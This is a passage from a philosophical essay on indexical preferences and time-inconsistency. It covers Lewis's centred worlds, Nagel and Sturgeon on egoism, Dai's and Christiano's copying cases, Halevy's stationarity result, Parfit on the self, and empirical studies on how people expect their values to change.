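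Lewis describes a similar pattern in belief. A madman called Heimson believes that he is David Hume. Hume believed the same of himself. They inhabit the same world, so if they believed the same proposition, they would both be right or both be wrong. But Hume was right and Heimson is wrong. Lewis's solution is that both men ascribe to themselves the property of being Hume, which only Hume has. Ann and Bob can likewise both want the property of getting the cake. One of them will be disappointed, but they haven't contradicted each other or themselves.

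Moore might answer that this changes the subject from what is good to what people want. In his view, the only reason I can have for seeking my own good is that my having it is good absolutely. If he is right, egoists pursue their own happiness for a bad reason or for none. That would be a serious criticism, but it wouldn't show that their preferences are incoherent. Ann can prefer that she get the cake without having any belief about whether her getting it would be good for the world.

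### Nagel and the split self

Nagel raises a subtler worry in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), beginning with prudence. As Adrian Piper sets out the argument in *Nagel's Internalism*, a person who acknowledges only the reasons she has at the time of acting has no reason to prepare for the future or to regret failing to prepare. She is dissociated from the other stages of her life. Nagel thinks judgements about what one has reason to do now must rest on judgements made from no particular time.

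Nagel then makes the same argument about persons that he made about times. Ann can describe her kitchen without saying who in it she is, and her description can include the sentence "Someone here has reason to get the cake." If the reason is purely selfish, she can accept that sentence and have no motivation to get the cake until she adds "and that someone is me". But the first sentence already contained the justification for getting it. So when Ann looks at herself from outside, Nagel argues, she loses an essential part of her first-person judgement. He calls this "practical solipsism", a failure to see oneself as one person among others who are equally real. He concludes that the only acceptable reasons are objective ones. Piper explains that an objective reason is a reason for everyone to promote the end, for each other as well as for themselves.

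Nicholas Sturgeon replied to Nagel in detail in 1974. His main objection, as Thomas (2026) reports it in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, is that Nagel needs two assumptions that don't fit together. The first is that a consideration can move me only if I recognise it as being about what I have reason to do, or can infer such a conclusion from it and my other beliefs. The second is that I set aside all information about who I am when I take up the impersonal standpoint. Given both, I could never connect an impersonal consideration to myself, so none could move me, including the objective reasons that Nagel wanted to keep. But if I may use what I know about myself, selfish reasons pass the test. Sturgeon's example is a baseball player who believes that the runner on first base has reason to try to steal second. This belief can move him if he also knows that he is the runner.

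Nagel gave up the argument. He later adopted Derek Parfit's terms and called a reason "agent-relative" if its general form refers essentially to the person who has it, and "agent-neutral" if it doesn't. He came to accept reasons of both kinds and to think we can understand both from outside. For example, I can judge that Ann has reason to want the cake for herself without being committed to wanting her to have it.

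Piper defends one step of the original argument, that if the impersonal judgement leaves Ann unmoved and adding the personal premise moves her, the impersonal reason cannot be what motivates her. A defender of indexical preferences can accept this. The function u(w, i, t) ranks worlds only once i and t are filled in, so Ann's location is part of her reason, and a description that omits it omits part of the reason. That omission need not make the description false or estrange Ann from it. Lewis makes a similar point about knowledge when he compares impersonal science to a map with no dot marking the map's own location, which is incomplete but does not misrepresent the countryside.

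An egoist also does not have to doubt that other people are real. In the formula for V(a), her beliefs about what exists go into P, and what she cares about goes into u. A solipsist gives no probability to worlds that contain other minds, whereas an egoist may be certain that Bob's disappointment will feel just as hers would and still give it no weight. Many people will think worse of her for that, but her beliefs and preferences are consistent.

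Separating P from u also answers the charge about prudence. Ann's preferences about cake are relative to time, but on Monday she gives a cake on Wednesday a weight of 0.35, so she has some reason on Monday to make sure there will be cake on Wednesday. Nagel's description fits only someone with no concern for later times.

Thomas tries to save Nagel's conclusion with a different argument. He imagines an impersonal being who knows every fact, including what it is like to be A and to be B, and who controls what everybody does. This being has no reason to make A favour A. If it then jumps into A's mind, it seems to discover "I am A". But it already knew that A has the sense of being A, so Thomas holds that it has learned nothing and gained no reason to put A's happiness first.

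This being resembles Lewis's gods, and Lewis would agree that it learns no new proposition, but not that it learns nothing. Even if Thomas is right that it learns nothing, his conclusion needs a further premise. The being treats A and B alike because it has no stake in either, and Thomas himself emphasises that it merely lacks a reason to do otherwise. A does have a stake, and had it before the being arrived. To show that A should give it up, Thomas would have to assume that only new information can justify caring more about one person than another, which an egoist denies. He does allow that an agent can use self-locating facts for one practical purpose, to work out whose toes she can wiggle and so what her options are.

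### Copies and independence

Dai found a more mathematical difficulty, which concerns the independence axiom. The axiom seems reasonable when p is the probability that a certain world is actual. If I prefer x to y, what I would have got in some other world should make no difference, because only one of the worlds is actual. But if p is the probability of being one copy rather than another, both copies exist, and what happens to one may well affect how much I like what happens to the other.

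In Dai's example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, button B gives them vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to receive a vaccine that works, so Dai says you should press C.

To see the conflict with independence, suppose that exactly one vaccine works, and that it is A with probability 0.8. Getting vaccine A then looks better than getting vaccine B. Pressing button A gets me vaccine A for certain. Pressing button C gets me vaccine A if I am the original and vaccine B if I am the clone, so it seems to differ only by giving me the worse vaccine in one of the two cases. By independence, I should prefer pressing A to pressing C. Yet if the other copy presses the same button as I do, pressing C guarantees that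 one of us is immune, while pressing A leaves a 0.2 chance that neither of us is.

The trouble comes from treating "I get vaccine A" as a complete outcome. A centred world includes the whole world, including what the other copy gets. Lewis's library example already reflects this, since its table lists which way the other man goes even though Lingens doesn't care. In the vaccine game, pressing A leads to a world where both copies get A, and pressing C leads to a world where the original gets A and the clone gets B. These worlds differ whichever copy I am. So the two gambles have no outcome in common, and independence does not require me to prefer either.

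Dai considered describing the consequences globally in this way, but objected that the probability of being at a location would then play no role. His objection holds for the goal he chose, "At least one of us is immune", because that goal is uncentred and doesn't depend on which copy I am. It doesn't hold for an egoist who wants to be immune herself. Let p now be her probability of being the original.

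| Both copies press | Chance that someone is immune | Chance that I am immune |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 1 | 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) |

The probability p appears only in the egoist's column. She prefers A to C unless she is sure she is the original, in which case she is indifferent between the two buttons.

He also thought that mixing outcomes across locations made no sense, because one world would need two different sets of consequences. But an agent can be unsure of her world and her location at the same time. Suppose both copies get A if a coin lands heads, and both get B if it lands tails. The experimenters then tell one copy, "Either the coin landed heads and you are the original, or it landed tails and you are the clone." If she gives each possibility probability one half, she faces a gamble between centres in two different worlds, each of which has only one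 set of consequences.

The game also raises a coordination problem that has little to do with centres. The table assumes that both copies press the same button. But a causal decision theorist doesn't treat her choice as determining the other copy's, so what she should do depends on what she expects the other copy to do. If she is certain that it will press A, she should press B, which guarantees that one of them gets the vaccine that works. Two strangers with no doubts about who they are could face the same problem.

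### Doing without the "I"

In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that indexicality is essential to explaining action. On their account, an agent's beliefs and desires may all be in the third person, and when they favour an act that the agent is able to perform, the agent performs it. Ann wants Ann to get the cake, believes that Ann will get it if Ann reaches out, and is able to make Ann's arm move, so she reaches. On this view, Perry's shopper had the ordinary problem of thinking of one man in two ways without realising it, like somebody who knows that Superman can fly but not that Clark Kent can.

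On this proposal, as in Thomas's remark about toes, who the agent is determines what it can do but need not appear in what it thinks. This is plausible for simple cases, but its implications for the gods are less clear. Each god already has every relevant third-person desire, yet one of them could still come to want to be the god with the manna. Cappelen and Dever might reply that he wants something under a particular name or description. But he knows everything that is true of both gods under every name, and still does not know that any of it is true of him.

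Other critics of Lewis ask what it is to ascribe a property to oneself. Anyone can think about the property of living on the tallest mountain without ascribing it to themselves, so Lewis's account depends heavily on the act of self-ascription, which he can seem to take for granted. This is a fair question for a theory of mind, but decision theory requires only that an agent can give different numbers to different positions in the same world, as Lingens does.

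Even if Cappelen and Dever are right, Dai's egoist still has a problem. Once it has become two people, we can describe their desires without an "I". The one with the choice wants pleasure for the chooser, and the other wants it for the other copy. The egoist can still foresee that the chooser will take 1 unit for the chooser, and can still prefer beforehand that the other copy get 2. Premise 1 is as true in this vocabulary as in Lewis's. But the egoist's shift now looks like losing one desire and gaining another, instead of seeing a single preference from a new centre.

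### One time only

In *Decision Theory*, Titelbaum describes the theory as a search for rational principles to evaluate the acts available to an agent "at any given moment". Such principles can permit an agent to reverse its preferences over time, as the copying case shows. Before the copying, the egoist wants the chooser to give the other copy 2 units, but once it knows that it is the chooser, it takes 1 unit for itself. Its utilities never change, and both rankings are complete, transitive and satisfy independence. Because these three requirements each apply to one ranking at a time, forbidding the reversal would take a further principle that relates the ranking before the copying to the ranking afterwards.

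## Does the conflict disappear once preferences are fully indexed?

A defender of indexical preferences can reply that the egoist's preferences don't change when it reverses. The egoist has wanted "that I have pleasure" all along. The same function u(w, i, t) describes its preferences at both times, and only the centre has changed. On this reply, the egoist's earlier and later selves contradict each other no more than Ann and Bob do over the cake.

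The defender is right that there is no contradiction, just as Ann doesn't contradict herself if she says "It is Monday" on Monday and denies it on Tuesday. But premise 1 requires only a later choice that the agent can foresee and now disprefers, and a single function can lead to such choices when she evaluates it from two different centres. Whether indexing also removes the conflict depends on how the function varies with the centre, and on what counts as "me".

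### A new preference or a new centre

Suppose Ann loves cake on Monday but no longer likes sweet things by Wednesday. Her function has changed, whereas if she were merely impatient, it would stay the same and only t would change. The two cases can be hard to tell apart, because her choices at any moment show only how she ranks things from that point in time.

We could write a single function for the Ann who stops liking cake, which gives cake a value of 1 when t is Monday and 0 when t is Wednesday. We could do the same for any series of goals, including those of a creature whose goals change completely every midnight, an example from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Some function will always fit all of an agent's choices, so finding one is no defence of the agent.

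The difference shows up when Ann loses track of the date. Suppose she wakes on Wednesday and thinks it equally likely to be Monday or Wednesday. If she has always had the function that assigns value to cake on Mondays only, a cake is now worth 0.5 to her. If her tastes have changed, a cake is worth nothing to her, whatever day she thinks it is.

### Discounting and Halevy's result

Economists draw a similar distinction for preferences over payments at different dates. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, defines three properties that these preferences can have. The notation (x, t + a) ∼ₜ (y, t + b) means that the agent, at time t, is indifferent between getting x after a delay of a and y after a delay of b. Let s be any other time.

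- Stationarity: (x, t + a) ∼ₜ (y, t + b) if and only if (x, s + a) ∼ₜ (y, s + b). Moving both payments by the same number of days makes no difference to how she ranks them today.
- Time invariance: (x, t + a) ∼ₜ (y, t + b) if and only if (x, s + a) ∼ₛ (y, s + b). She ranks payments in the same way on every day, provided they are the same distance from that day.
- Time consistency: (x, t + a) ∼ₜ (y, t + b) if and only if (x, t + a) ∼ₛ (y, t + b). She ranks payments with fixed dates in the same way on every day.

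Time invariance is the economic counterpart of keeping one centred function while "now" moves. Halevy proves that any two of time invariance, time consistency and stationarity imply the third. Suppose Ann's preferences are time-invariant and time-consistent, and at time t she is indifferent between receiving x after delay a and y after delay b. By invariance, she will be indifferent at a later time s between the same payments after the same delays. By consistency, she is already indifferent at t between receiving x at s + a and y at s + b. Her preferences are therefore stationary, since postponing both payments equally leaves her indifferent. The other two proofs combine the definitions in the same way.

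To illustrate the result, suppose four people choose between one cake on Wednesday and two on Thursday. Ann has the same weights as before (1 for a cake today, then 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3 for the next three days). Carl multiplies the value of a cake by 0.6 for each day of delay. Dora has Ann's Monday weights but attaches them to the dates, so a cake on Wednesday always counts for 0.35 and one on Thursday for 0.3. On Monday, Emil discounts as Carl does, but by Wednesday he has become more impatient and multiplies by 0.4 for each day of delay.

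| | Monday: one cake or two | Wednesday: one cake or two | Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.35 or 0.6 | 1 or 0.8 | No | Yes | No |
| Carl | 0.36 or 0.432 | 1 or 1.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dora | 0.35 or 0.6 | 0.35 or 0.6 | No | No | Yes |
| Emil | 0.36 or 0.432 | 1 or 0.8 | Yes | No | No |

Ann and Emil both plan on Monday to wait for two cakes, and both take the single cake on Wednesday. Emil's function has changed and Ann's hasn't, but that doesn't make Monday's Ann any better off. Because Ann's preferences are time-invariant, they could be time-consistent only if they were also stationary, and they aren't.

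Carl's preference refers to "now" as much as Ann's does, yet he always does what he earlier wanted. As Wednesday approaches, the weights of both cakes grow in the same proportion, so their ranking never changes. Premise 1 is therefore false of some time-relative preferences. This is only a modest success for indexing, because Carl would make the same choices among future cakes if he gave each date a fixed weight and ignored what day it was.

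Dora's preference makes no reference to "now." She ranks dated cakes just as Ann does on Monday, so Monday's Ann would like Wednesday's Ann to have Dora's preference. In Halevy's terms, premise 4 predicts that Ann will give up time invariance to get time consistency. Groups may face a similar trade-off. Millner (2018) argues in *Time consistency* that a group can choose consistently over time if we don't assume that its preferences are time-invariant.

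Halevy also tested which of these patterns people follow. First-year economics students at the University of British Columbia chose between $100 at once and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later. They also chose between the same amounts paid four and five weeks later, then chose again when the four weeks were up. Of 117 students in the main experiment, 61 made inconsistent choices about the $100 payments, if we take each choice to express a strict preference. Only 12 of those 61 had time-invariant preferences, like Ann. The other 49 were more like Emil, because in week four they ranked payments with the same delays differently than they had at the start.

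These results suggest that the fixed function with a moving centre describes only a minority of actual reversals. But the students were choosing between money payments, and a student who has run out of cash by week four may take the immediate payment without any change in what she basically wants. Halevy finds some support for this explanation. Of 25 students who always took the earlier payment in at least one list where it was immediate, only 4 made time-invariant choices.

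In *Time consistency and stationarity*, Schwarz doubts that time invariance means that an agent's centred preferences stay the same. Suppose you like a glass of wine now and then, but not every day. You had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so you would like some today. You will have wine in nine days, so you would rather not have any in ten. Ten days later, you would still rather not have any. Your preferences are time-consistent but not stationary, so by Halevy's result they can't be time-invariant, even though your taste for wine hasn't changed.

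Schwarz traces the problem to a hidden assumption that the value of wine on one day doesn't depend on what you drink on other days. Halevy denies making any such assumption. If outcomes are whole histories that include the past, invariance and consistency no longer imply stationarity. Centred worlds already include the whole history, so Halevy's result doesn't apply to them directly, but a simpler version does. If an agent keeps one function u(w, i, t), her earlier and later selves agree about two worlds only if the function ranks those worlds in the same order at both times.

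### Three meanings of "me"

Someone who wants "that I be spared pain" might have any of three preferences, depending on what "I" covers.

- The whole persisting person: u counts all of i's pain, whenever it occurs, and t makes no difference.
- The momentary stage: u counts only what i feels at t.
- The person at the time of evaluation: u counts i's whole life, but the weight of each part depends on how it is placed relative to t. Ann's impatience is of this kind.

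If Ann cares equally about every part of her life, ordinary survival creates no conflict. She will put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid a week of toothache, and she will think this worthwhile before, during and after the appointment.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, shows how differently a momentary stage would choose. Suppose I am in agony that will end for ever in a minute. I can press a button that stops it at once, but then it will return within a few minutes and last for fifty years. If I should care only about my present state of mind, I should press the button. Parfit calls this view the Egoism of the Present and finds it absurd in this form. He also doubts that "me-now" is the sort of thing that can have interests.

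Premise 1 isn't true of this egoist. Nothing his later stages do can affect how he feels now, so he disprefers none of their choices and has no reason to alter those stages. They will have reason to resent much of what he does, but they can't alter him because he is in their past. He avoids the conflict only because he doesn't care about his future, and caring about one's future is a large part of what people usually mean by self-interest.

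Parfit's hospital case, *My Past or Future Operations*, shows the preference that pain be over. I wake in hospital with no memory of the last few hours. My surgery is safe but must be done without anaesthetic, and afterwards the staff make patients forget it. The nurse knows that I am one of two patients, but not which. Either I had a ten-hour operation yesterday, or I will have a one-hour operation later today. Parfit would much prefer to have had the ten-hour operation, and expects that most of us would too. In a second version, the staff don't make patients forget, and I remember being in pain yesterday but not for how long. Either I had five hours of pain and am finished, or I had two hours and have one more to come. Again, most of us would prefer the five hours, although that means a life with more pain.

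A preference about the whole persisting person can't explain why I would rather have a longer pain behind me than a shorter one ahead. It ranks one hour of pain above ten and three above five, so I ought to be sorry to learn that my operation is over. A preference about the momentary stage can't explain it either, because I am not in pain now in either case. A preference about the person at the time of evaluation can explain it, if she gives past pain no weight. Suppose that on Monday she compares ten hours of pain on Tuesday with one hour on Wednesday evening. She prefers the one hour. By Wednesday morning she prefers the ten, because they would be in the past and count for nothing, while the one hour would still be ahead of her.

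Her ranking has reversed, but the reversal doesn't lead her to choose anything that goes against what she wanted on Monday. All the options still open on Wednesday share the same past. If she adds up the hours of pain, she will choose the option with the fewest still to come, and her Monday self would agree. The two don't clash because no one can change the past. Parfit notes that religious people might pray for their pain to be in the past, since God could have foreseen the prayer and granted it in advance. If that worked, the patient on Wednesday would pray for ten hours of pain on Tuesday, and her Monday self would have good reason to stop her.

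### The bell in two cities

Copying lets a later self act on a preference of this kind. Christiano approaches this through three cases. At 7 a.m. he thinks there is a 50% chance that a bell will ring at 8. He cares equally about the Paul in the world where it rings and the Paul in the world where it doesn't, so he doesn't mind which of them stubs his toe. At 8:01, having heard the bell, he would much rather that the Paul in the silent world stubbed his toe.

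A natural reply is that only his beliefs have changed. He cared about Paul all along, and at 8 he learned which world is real. In the expected utility formula, the probability of the world with the bell rose from 0.5 to 1, while u stayed the same.

So Christiano changes the case. At 7 someone duplicates him and sends the copies to two cities, and the bell will ring in only one of them. Both Pauls are now real, so neither has to learn which world is actual. Until 8, each copy is indifferent about which Paul stubs his toe. After that, the one who heard the bell prefers that the other stub his. Someone might reply that each copy cared about himself throughout and was unsure which Paul he was. Centred worlds make this reply precise. Each copy starts by assigning probability 0.5 to being the Paul at each centre, and then one of these probabilities goes to 1, but the function u need not change.

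Even so, the copies can end up in conflict. Suppose the Paul who hears the bell must either stub his toe once or make the other Paul stub his toe twice. Before 8, a copy who doesn't know which Paul he is expects to stub his toe 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 times if the Paul who hears the bell accepts the pain, and 0.5 × 2 = 1 time if that Paul passes it on. He therefore wants the Paul who hears the bell to accept it. But if he then hears the bell, he will pass it on. Premise 1 is true of him even though he has only learned where he is.

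In the last case, Christiano considers Paul before the copying, when he knows it is about to happen. This Paul isn't unsure which copy he is, because there are no copies yet. He cares about both of his successors, but at some point between then and the bell, he comes to care about only one. Christiano sees little way to deny that this is inconsistent. He finds it very unpersuasive to reply that Paul only ever cared about himself and was unsure which copy he would become, since he sees no reason to think there is a fact about which copy that is. He thinks it is only a verbal question whether Paul's preferences changed, or whether Paul still cares about "the real me" and the meaning of that phrase changed.

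The two descriptions of Paul's preference are not quite equivalent. Suppose a drug makes the Paul who heard the bell forget which city he is in. If his preference was always about "me", he returns to the ranking he had before 8 and wants the Paul in the city with the bell to accept the single stubbed toe. If the bell gave him a new preference in favour of the Paul in that city, he will still want that Paul spared, even while he thinks he may well be the other one.

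The difference may matter to premise 5. It seems arbitrary for the sound of a bell to change whom Paul fundamentally cares about, but it doesn't seem arbitrary for "me" to refer to different people at different centres. For premise 1, Christiano is right, because on both descriptions Paul wants the same thing before the copying, the Paul who hears the bell does the same thing, and the earlier Paul would pay to prevent the later one from doing it.

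### Two persons who share a stage

Lewis offers another account of Paul before the copying, on which he is already two people. In "Survival and Identity", Lewis wanted to combine the claim that mental continuity and connectedness, a relation he calls R, matter in survival with the common-sense claim that identity matters, that it must be me who survives. These claims seem to conflict when someone divides, since one person can't be identical to two. Lewis answers that a person is a series of momentary stages linked by R, so a case of division involves two persons from the start. These persons, C1 and C2, share their stages up to the split, as two roads can share a stretch before a fork.

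In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit objected that the answer fails if C1 dies soon after the split and C2 lives on. The shared stage S is R-related to C2's later stages, so on Lewis's account C1 has what matters in survival. But those later stages belong to C2, so Parfit asks, "But isn't this the wrong person?"

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replies that C1 could not have wanted his own survival in the first place. S does the thinking for both men, and it can't want one thing on behalf of C1 and another on behalf of C2. Any desire it has for survival must be a plural one, and there are two candidates:

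- Weak: let at least one of us survive.
- Strong: let all of us survive.

C2's survival satisfies the weak desire, which C1 shares. Lewis thinks this is the desire that matters. If the two men had the strong desire, it would be unsatisfied for both, but C2 clearly gets what matters to him. Lewis also discusses a kind of insurance from Justin Leiber's novel *Beyond Rejection*. A company records your mind from time to time, and after a fatal accident it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. The person who dies in the accident doesn't come back, so the scheme satisfies only the weak desire. Lewis concludes that if you would be fairly content with it, your desire to survive is mostly the weak one.

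He argues that even people who don't expect to divide must have the weak desire. If C1 and C2 don't know they will split, they will think "let me survive". But "me" presupposes that S belongs to one person, which is false, so nothing could satisfy that desire. Yet C2 gets what he wanted, so both men must also have had the weak, plural desire.

The two readings need a small extension to cover the copying case, because survival is all or nothing and pleasure comes in amounts. On the extended weak reading, an option is worth as much to a stage as it gives to the best-off person who includes that stage. On the extended strong reading, it is worth as much as it gives to the worst-off such person. After the split, each stage belongs to only one person, so the two readings coincide.

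| | A: 1 unit to the chooser | B: 2 units to the other copy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared stage, weak reading | 1 | 2 |
| Shared stage, strong reading | 0 | 0 |
| Chooser's stage after the split | 1 | 0 |

On the weak reading, the shared stage wants the chooser to pick B. This preference doesn't depend on a probability of becoming one copy or the other, so Lewis can explain why the egoist prefers B without relying on the fact that Christiano doubts. On the strong reading, the shared stage is indifferent because each option leaves one copy with nothing, so premise 1 is false. This indifference depends on the payoffs. If B gave the chooser 0.5 units and the other copy 2, the shared stage would prefer B by 2 to 1 on the weak reading and by 0.5 to 0 on the strong reading. The chooser would still take A, which gives it 1 unit instead of 0.5.

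Lewis's account gives the defender of indexing what he asked for. Here, as in the paper where he introduced centred desires, Lewis takes the subject of a desire to be a stage. The shared stage wants the property of being a stage of *some* person who does well, and the chooser's stage can want the same property. Before the split, either of two people could give a stage this property by doing well. Afterwards only one can, so the shared stage wants B and the chooser's stage wants A, although the desire is the same. The conflict still remains, and the chooser may even remember wanting B before he was able, as he is now, to want something for himself alone.

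Parfit rejects Lewis's attempt at reconciliation and holds that what matters is R, not identity. This doesn't settle the conflict either, because R links the egoist before the split to both copies but doesn't link the copies to each other. If her self-concern follows R, she will care about both copies before the split, but afterward each copy will care only about itself.

### Why "I" but not "now"?

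Of the three meanings of "me", only the whole persisting person gives prudence its usual form, in which a later toothache counts as much as a present one. Parfit calls this view the Self-interest Theory, which says that each person has most reason to do what is best for himself over his whole life. He argues that the theory is unstable because it lets me give special weight to myself, as the one acting, but not to the present, although I am acting now. He develops this objection from a question Henry Sidgwick raised about why an egoist should give up a present pleasure for a greater future one if he won't give up his own happiness for someone else's.

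Parfit's "appeal to full relativity" develops the objection in three claims. The modest claim is that if reasons can be relative to a person, they can also be relative to that person at the time of acting. The bolder claims are that reasons must be fully relative if they are relative at all, and that we must treat "I" and "now" alike. If I accept that I can rationally ignore desires that are not mine, I must then also accept that I can rationally ignore, now, desires that are not mine now. But anyone who holds the Self-interest Theory must accept the first principle and reject the second, because the theory requires them to give their future desires equal weight.

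This leaves the Self-interest Theory open to attack from two sides. On one side, theories such as utilitarianism give no special weight to the agent or to the present. On the other, the Present-aim Theory tells me to do what would best fulfil my present desires, provided they are not irrational. It differs from the Egoism of the Present because my present desires can include a desire for my future to go well, or for Venice to be saved after my death. If I am self-interested and ask the utilitarian why I should take up any point of view but my own, the Present-aim theorist can ask me why I should take up any but my present one.

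In *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, Adams (1989) sees no reason why people who find the Self-interest Theory intuitive should need an argument for treating persons and times differently. Parfit himself gives pain a rational importance that he wouldn't give to the smell of eucalyptus, and he offers no argument for that. This is a good answer to the bolder claims that the self-interested person is inconsistent. Parfit also says that the analogy between "I" and "now" is only formal, and that times do not resemble people. But the objection doesn't refute the modest claim, which is enough to support the reply about indexing. If Monday's Ann can have a reason that Wednesday's Ann lacks, they can want different things without either of them making a mistake.

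In these terms, full relativity supports taking "me" to mean the person at the time of evaluation. That meaning also best fits the patient's relief and Paul's concern for both of his successors, and it is the one that leaves most of the conflict in place.

| What "me" covers | Ordinary survival | Wanting pain to be past | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole persisting person | No conflict | No reversal, but no relief either | Depends on which copy, if any, is the same person |
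| Momentary stage | The earlier stage doesn't care | No preference either way | The earlier stage doesn't care |
| Person at the time of evaluation | Conflict for Ann, none for Carl | The ranking reverses, but there is no choice to act on it | Conflict if she cares enough about both copies |

If the egoist before the split is a whole persisting person who will become the other copy, then the chooser is a different person, and their conflict is like Ann's with Bob. If the egoist is already two people before the split, as Lewis thinks, she has a plural desire then and a singular one afterward.

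Indexing therefore removes the conflict itself only when the later self has no choice that the earlier self would mind: when the ranking stays the same over time, when the past is fixed, or when the earlier self has no stake in what happens next. None of these cases applies to the egoist who cares about both copies. The chooser's preference does not contradict the egoist's, but the egoist still loses half a unit by her own reckoning if she leaves that preference as it is.

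## What does lasting human self-concern show?

People have had a long time to reflect on their self-concern, and few try to get rid of it. Most adults know that in ten years they will want some things they don't want today. They still save for their old age and dread future illnesses, and they make little effort to care about strangers as much as about themselves. This looks like evidence against the de-indexicalization argument, which says that reflection gives agents a reason to drop their indexical preferences.

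The strength of the evidence depends partly on what kind of change people expect. Ann may expect to have different values in ten years. She may expect so little of her present character and plans to survive that the later Ann seems to her more like a relative than herself. Or she may expect only that "me, now" will refer to a later moment, while she goes on wanting the same things for herself. Only the third case bears directly on Premise 1, which concerns a later stage with the same indexical preference.

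### The young Russian

Parfit's example of a young Russian in *Reasons and Persons* shows how changed values can set someone against his later self. The Russian will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but fears his ideals will fade before then. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse, even if he later asks her to agree. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of the man who asks as a corrupted later self, not as the husband she made the promise to.

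The Russian's preference that the peasants get the land is already uncentred. It ranks worlds by who owns the land, regardless of who he is in them or what the date is. His preference has the form recommended in Premise 4, but this doesn't protect him, because the danger is that he will lose that preference. If the conflicts people foresee are mostly like his, they have no reason to expect that becoming impartial would help.

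He also limits what his later self can do without changing what that self wants, so the older man can still want the land but won't be able to keep it.

### How much change people expect

People may not expect their values to change very much. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, recruited most of their participants through the website of a French television programme about happiness. In their first study, 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 filled in a short personality questionnaire. A random half then filled it in again as they would have ten years earlier, and the rest as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, so they compared 30-year-olds' forecasts with 40-year-olds' accounts of the same decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years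 older reported.

They found the same gap for values among 2,717 people. Another 7,130 said whether their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and kind of holiday had changed in the past ten years or would change in the next ten. Again, people predicted less change than older people remembered. In the last study, 170 people said how much they would pay for a concert ticket. Those who named their current favourite band would pay $129 on average to see it in ten years, while those who named their favourite band of ten years ago would pay $80 to see it that week.

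Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the researchers relied on people's memories of themselves and had no data on actual change. Their paper offers a partial answer. It compares the television viewers' answers with an American survey that measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart, using correlations in which a lower figure means more change. The correlation was 0.52 for the Americans, 0.51 for the change that the viewers remembered, and 0.65 for the change that they predicted. The viewers therefore seem to have remembered accurately how much they had changed and to have underestimated how much they would change. But the Americans answered a different questionnaire from the viewers, and did so on two separate occasions, so ordinary noise in their answers would make them seem to have changed more than they did.

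Berreby reported another objection, from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg: someone who can't name any particular thing about herself that will change may still be sure that something will. Suppose each of Ann's five favourites has a 40% chance of changing. "The same" is the best guess about each one, so she predicts no changes, although she ought to expect two. The gap also appeared when Quoidbach and colleagues asked 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would. Still, Ellenberg's point seems to explain part of the result about favourites. Participants had answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the researchers reduced to "same" or "different" for their main analysis. On the full scale, where people could express some doubt, the effect was about a third as large, though still statistically significant.

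People who underestimate how much their values will change do little to guard against it, which may explain why so few behave like the Russian. It can't explain why people accept a moved centre, because Ann can know that next week's dental appointment will eventually be last week's without predicting her future tastes.

### Caring less about a distant self

Weaker ties to a later self could also make people care less about what happens to it. Parfit thought this could be reasonable, since less of what we are now will survive into the further future. *On Intertemporal Selfishness* (Bartels and Urminsky, 2011) tested whether people behave this way.

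Researchers approached 141 students at an American university one or two weeks before graduation. Some read that graduation radically changes a person's core identity, and others read that identity is fixed by the end of adolescence. The students then chose between a $120 gift certificate in a week and certificates worth from $120 to $240 in a year, knowing that one of them would win a certificate they had chosen. Excluding seven students who had not summarised the passage correctly, those who had read that they would change wanted an average of $67 extra for waiting, compared with $51 for those who had read that they would stay the same.

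The passage might have worked by making students unsure what they would want to buy in a year. To test this, the researchers gave similar passages to 118 people aged 18 to 29. They asked half to commit to a shop at once and let the other half wait to choose until the certificate became usable. Worry about changed tastes should matter less to people who can choose later, but the passage affected both halves about equally. With so few people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

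In a third study, researchers asked 97 undergraduates how easily they could think of reasons why their identity would stay stable over the next year, without telling them anything about how much they would change. Some had to imagine finding two reasons, which seemed easy, and others ten, which seemed hard. Those who imagined finding two felt more connected to their later selves and were willing to wait 1.8 months longer, on average, for a $2,000 laptop to get cheaper. They also valued money in a year at 65% of money today, compared with 48% for the others.

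The evidence is mixed. Bartels and Urminsky report that Shane Frederick had earlier found no correlation between people's sense of connection and their patience. In a later chapter, Urminsky and Bartels note that how much a person's features overlap at two times is not always the best predictor of whether others judge her to be the same person, so "connection" may not be a single thing that one question can measure.

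These experiments show people caring less about a later self, which is different from disliking what that self will choose. We can connect this to premise 1 by treating Ann's weights for cake as a measure of how close she feels to herself on each day. If her closeness fell by the same proportion every day, she would discount as Carl does and never reverse her preference. If it fell steeply overnight and slowly after that, she would reverse on Wednesday, as she does with her own weights. Feeling less close to later selves therefore produces the conflict only if closeness falls by different proportions from day to day. It also reduces how much Ann would give up to avoid the conflict. If she cared half as much about every later day, her gain on Monday from making Wednesday's Ann wait would fall from 0.25 to 0.125.

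### Locked savings accounts

Some people do act against a later self that differs from their present self only in its position in time. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, using hypothetical choices between sums of money to identify those who, like Ann, are more impatient about today than about later dates. The bank then offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that would lock up their deposits until a date or total they had set. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, so clients earned nothing extra for accepting the lock.

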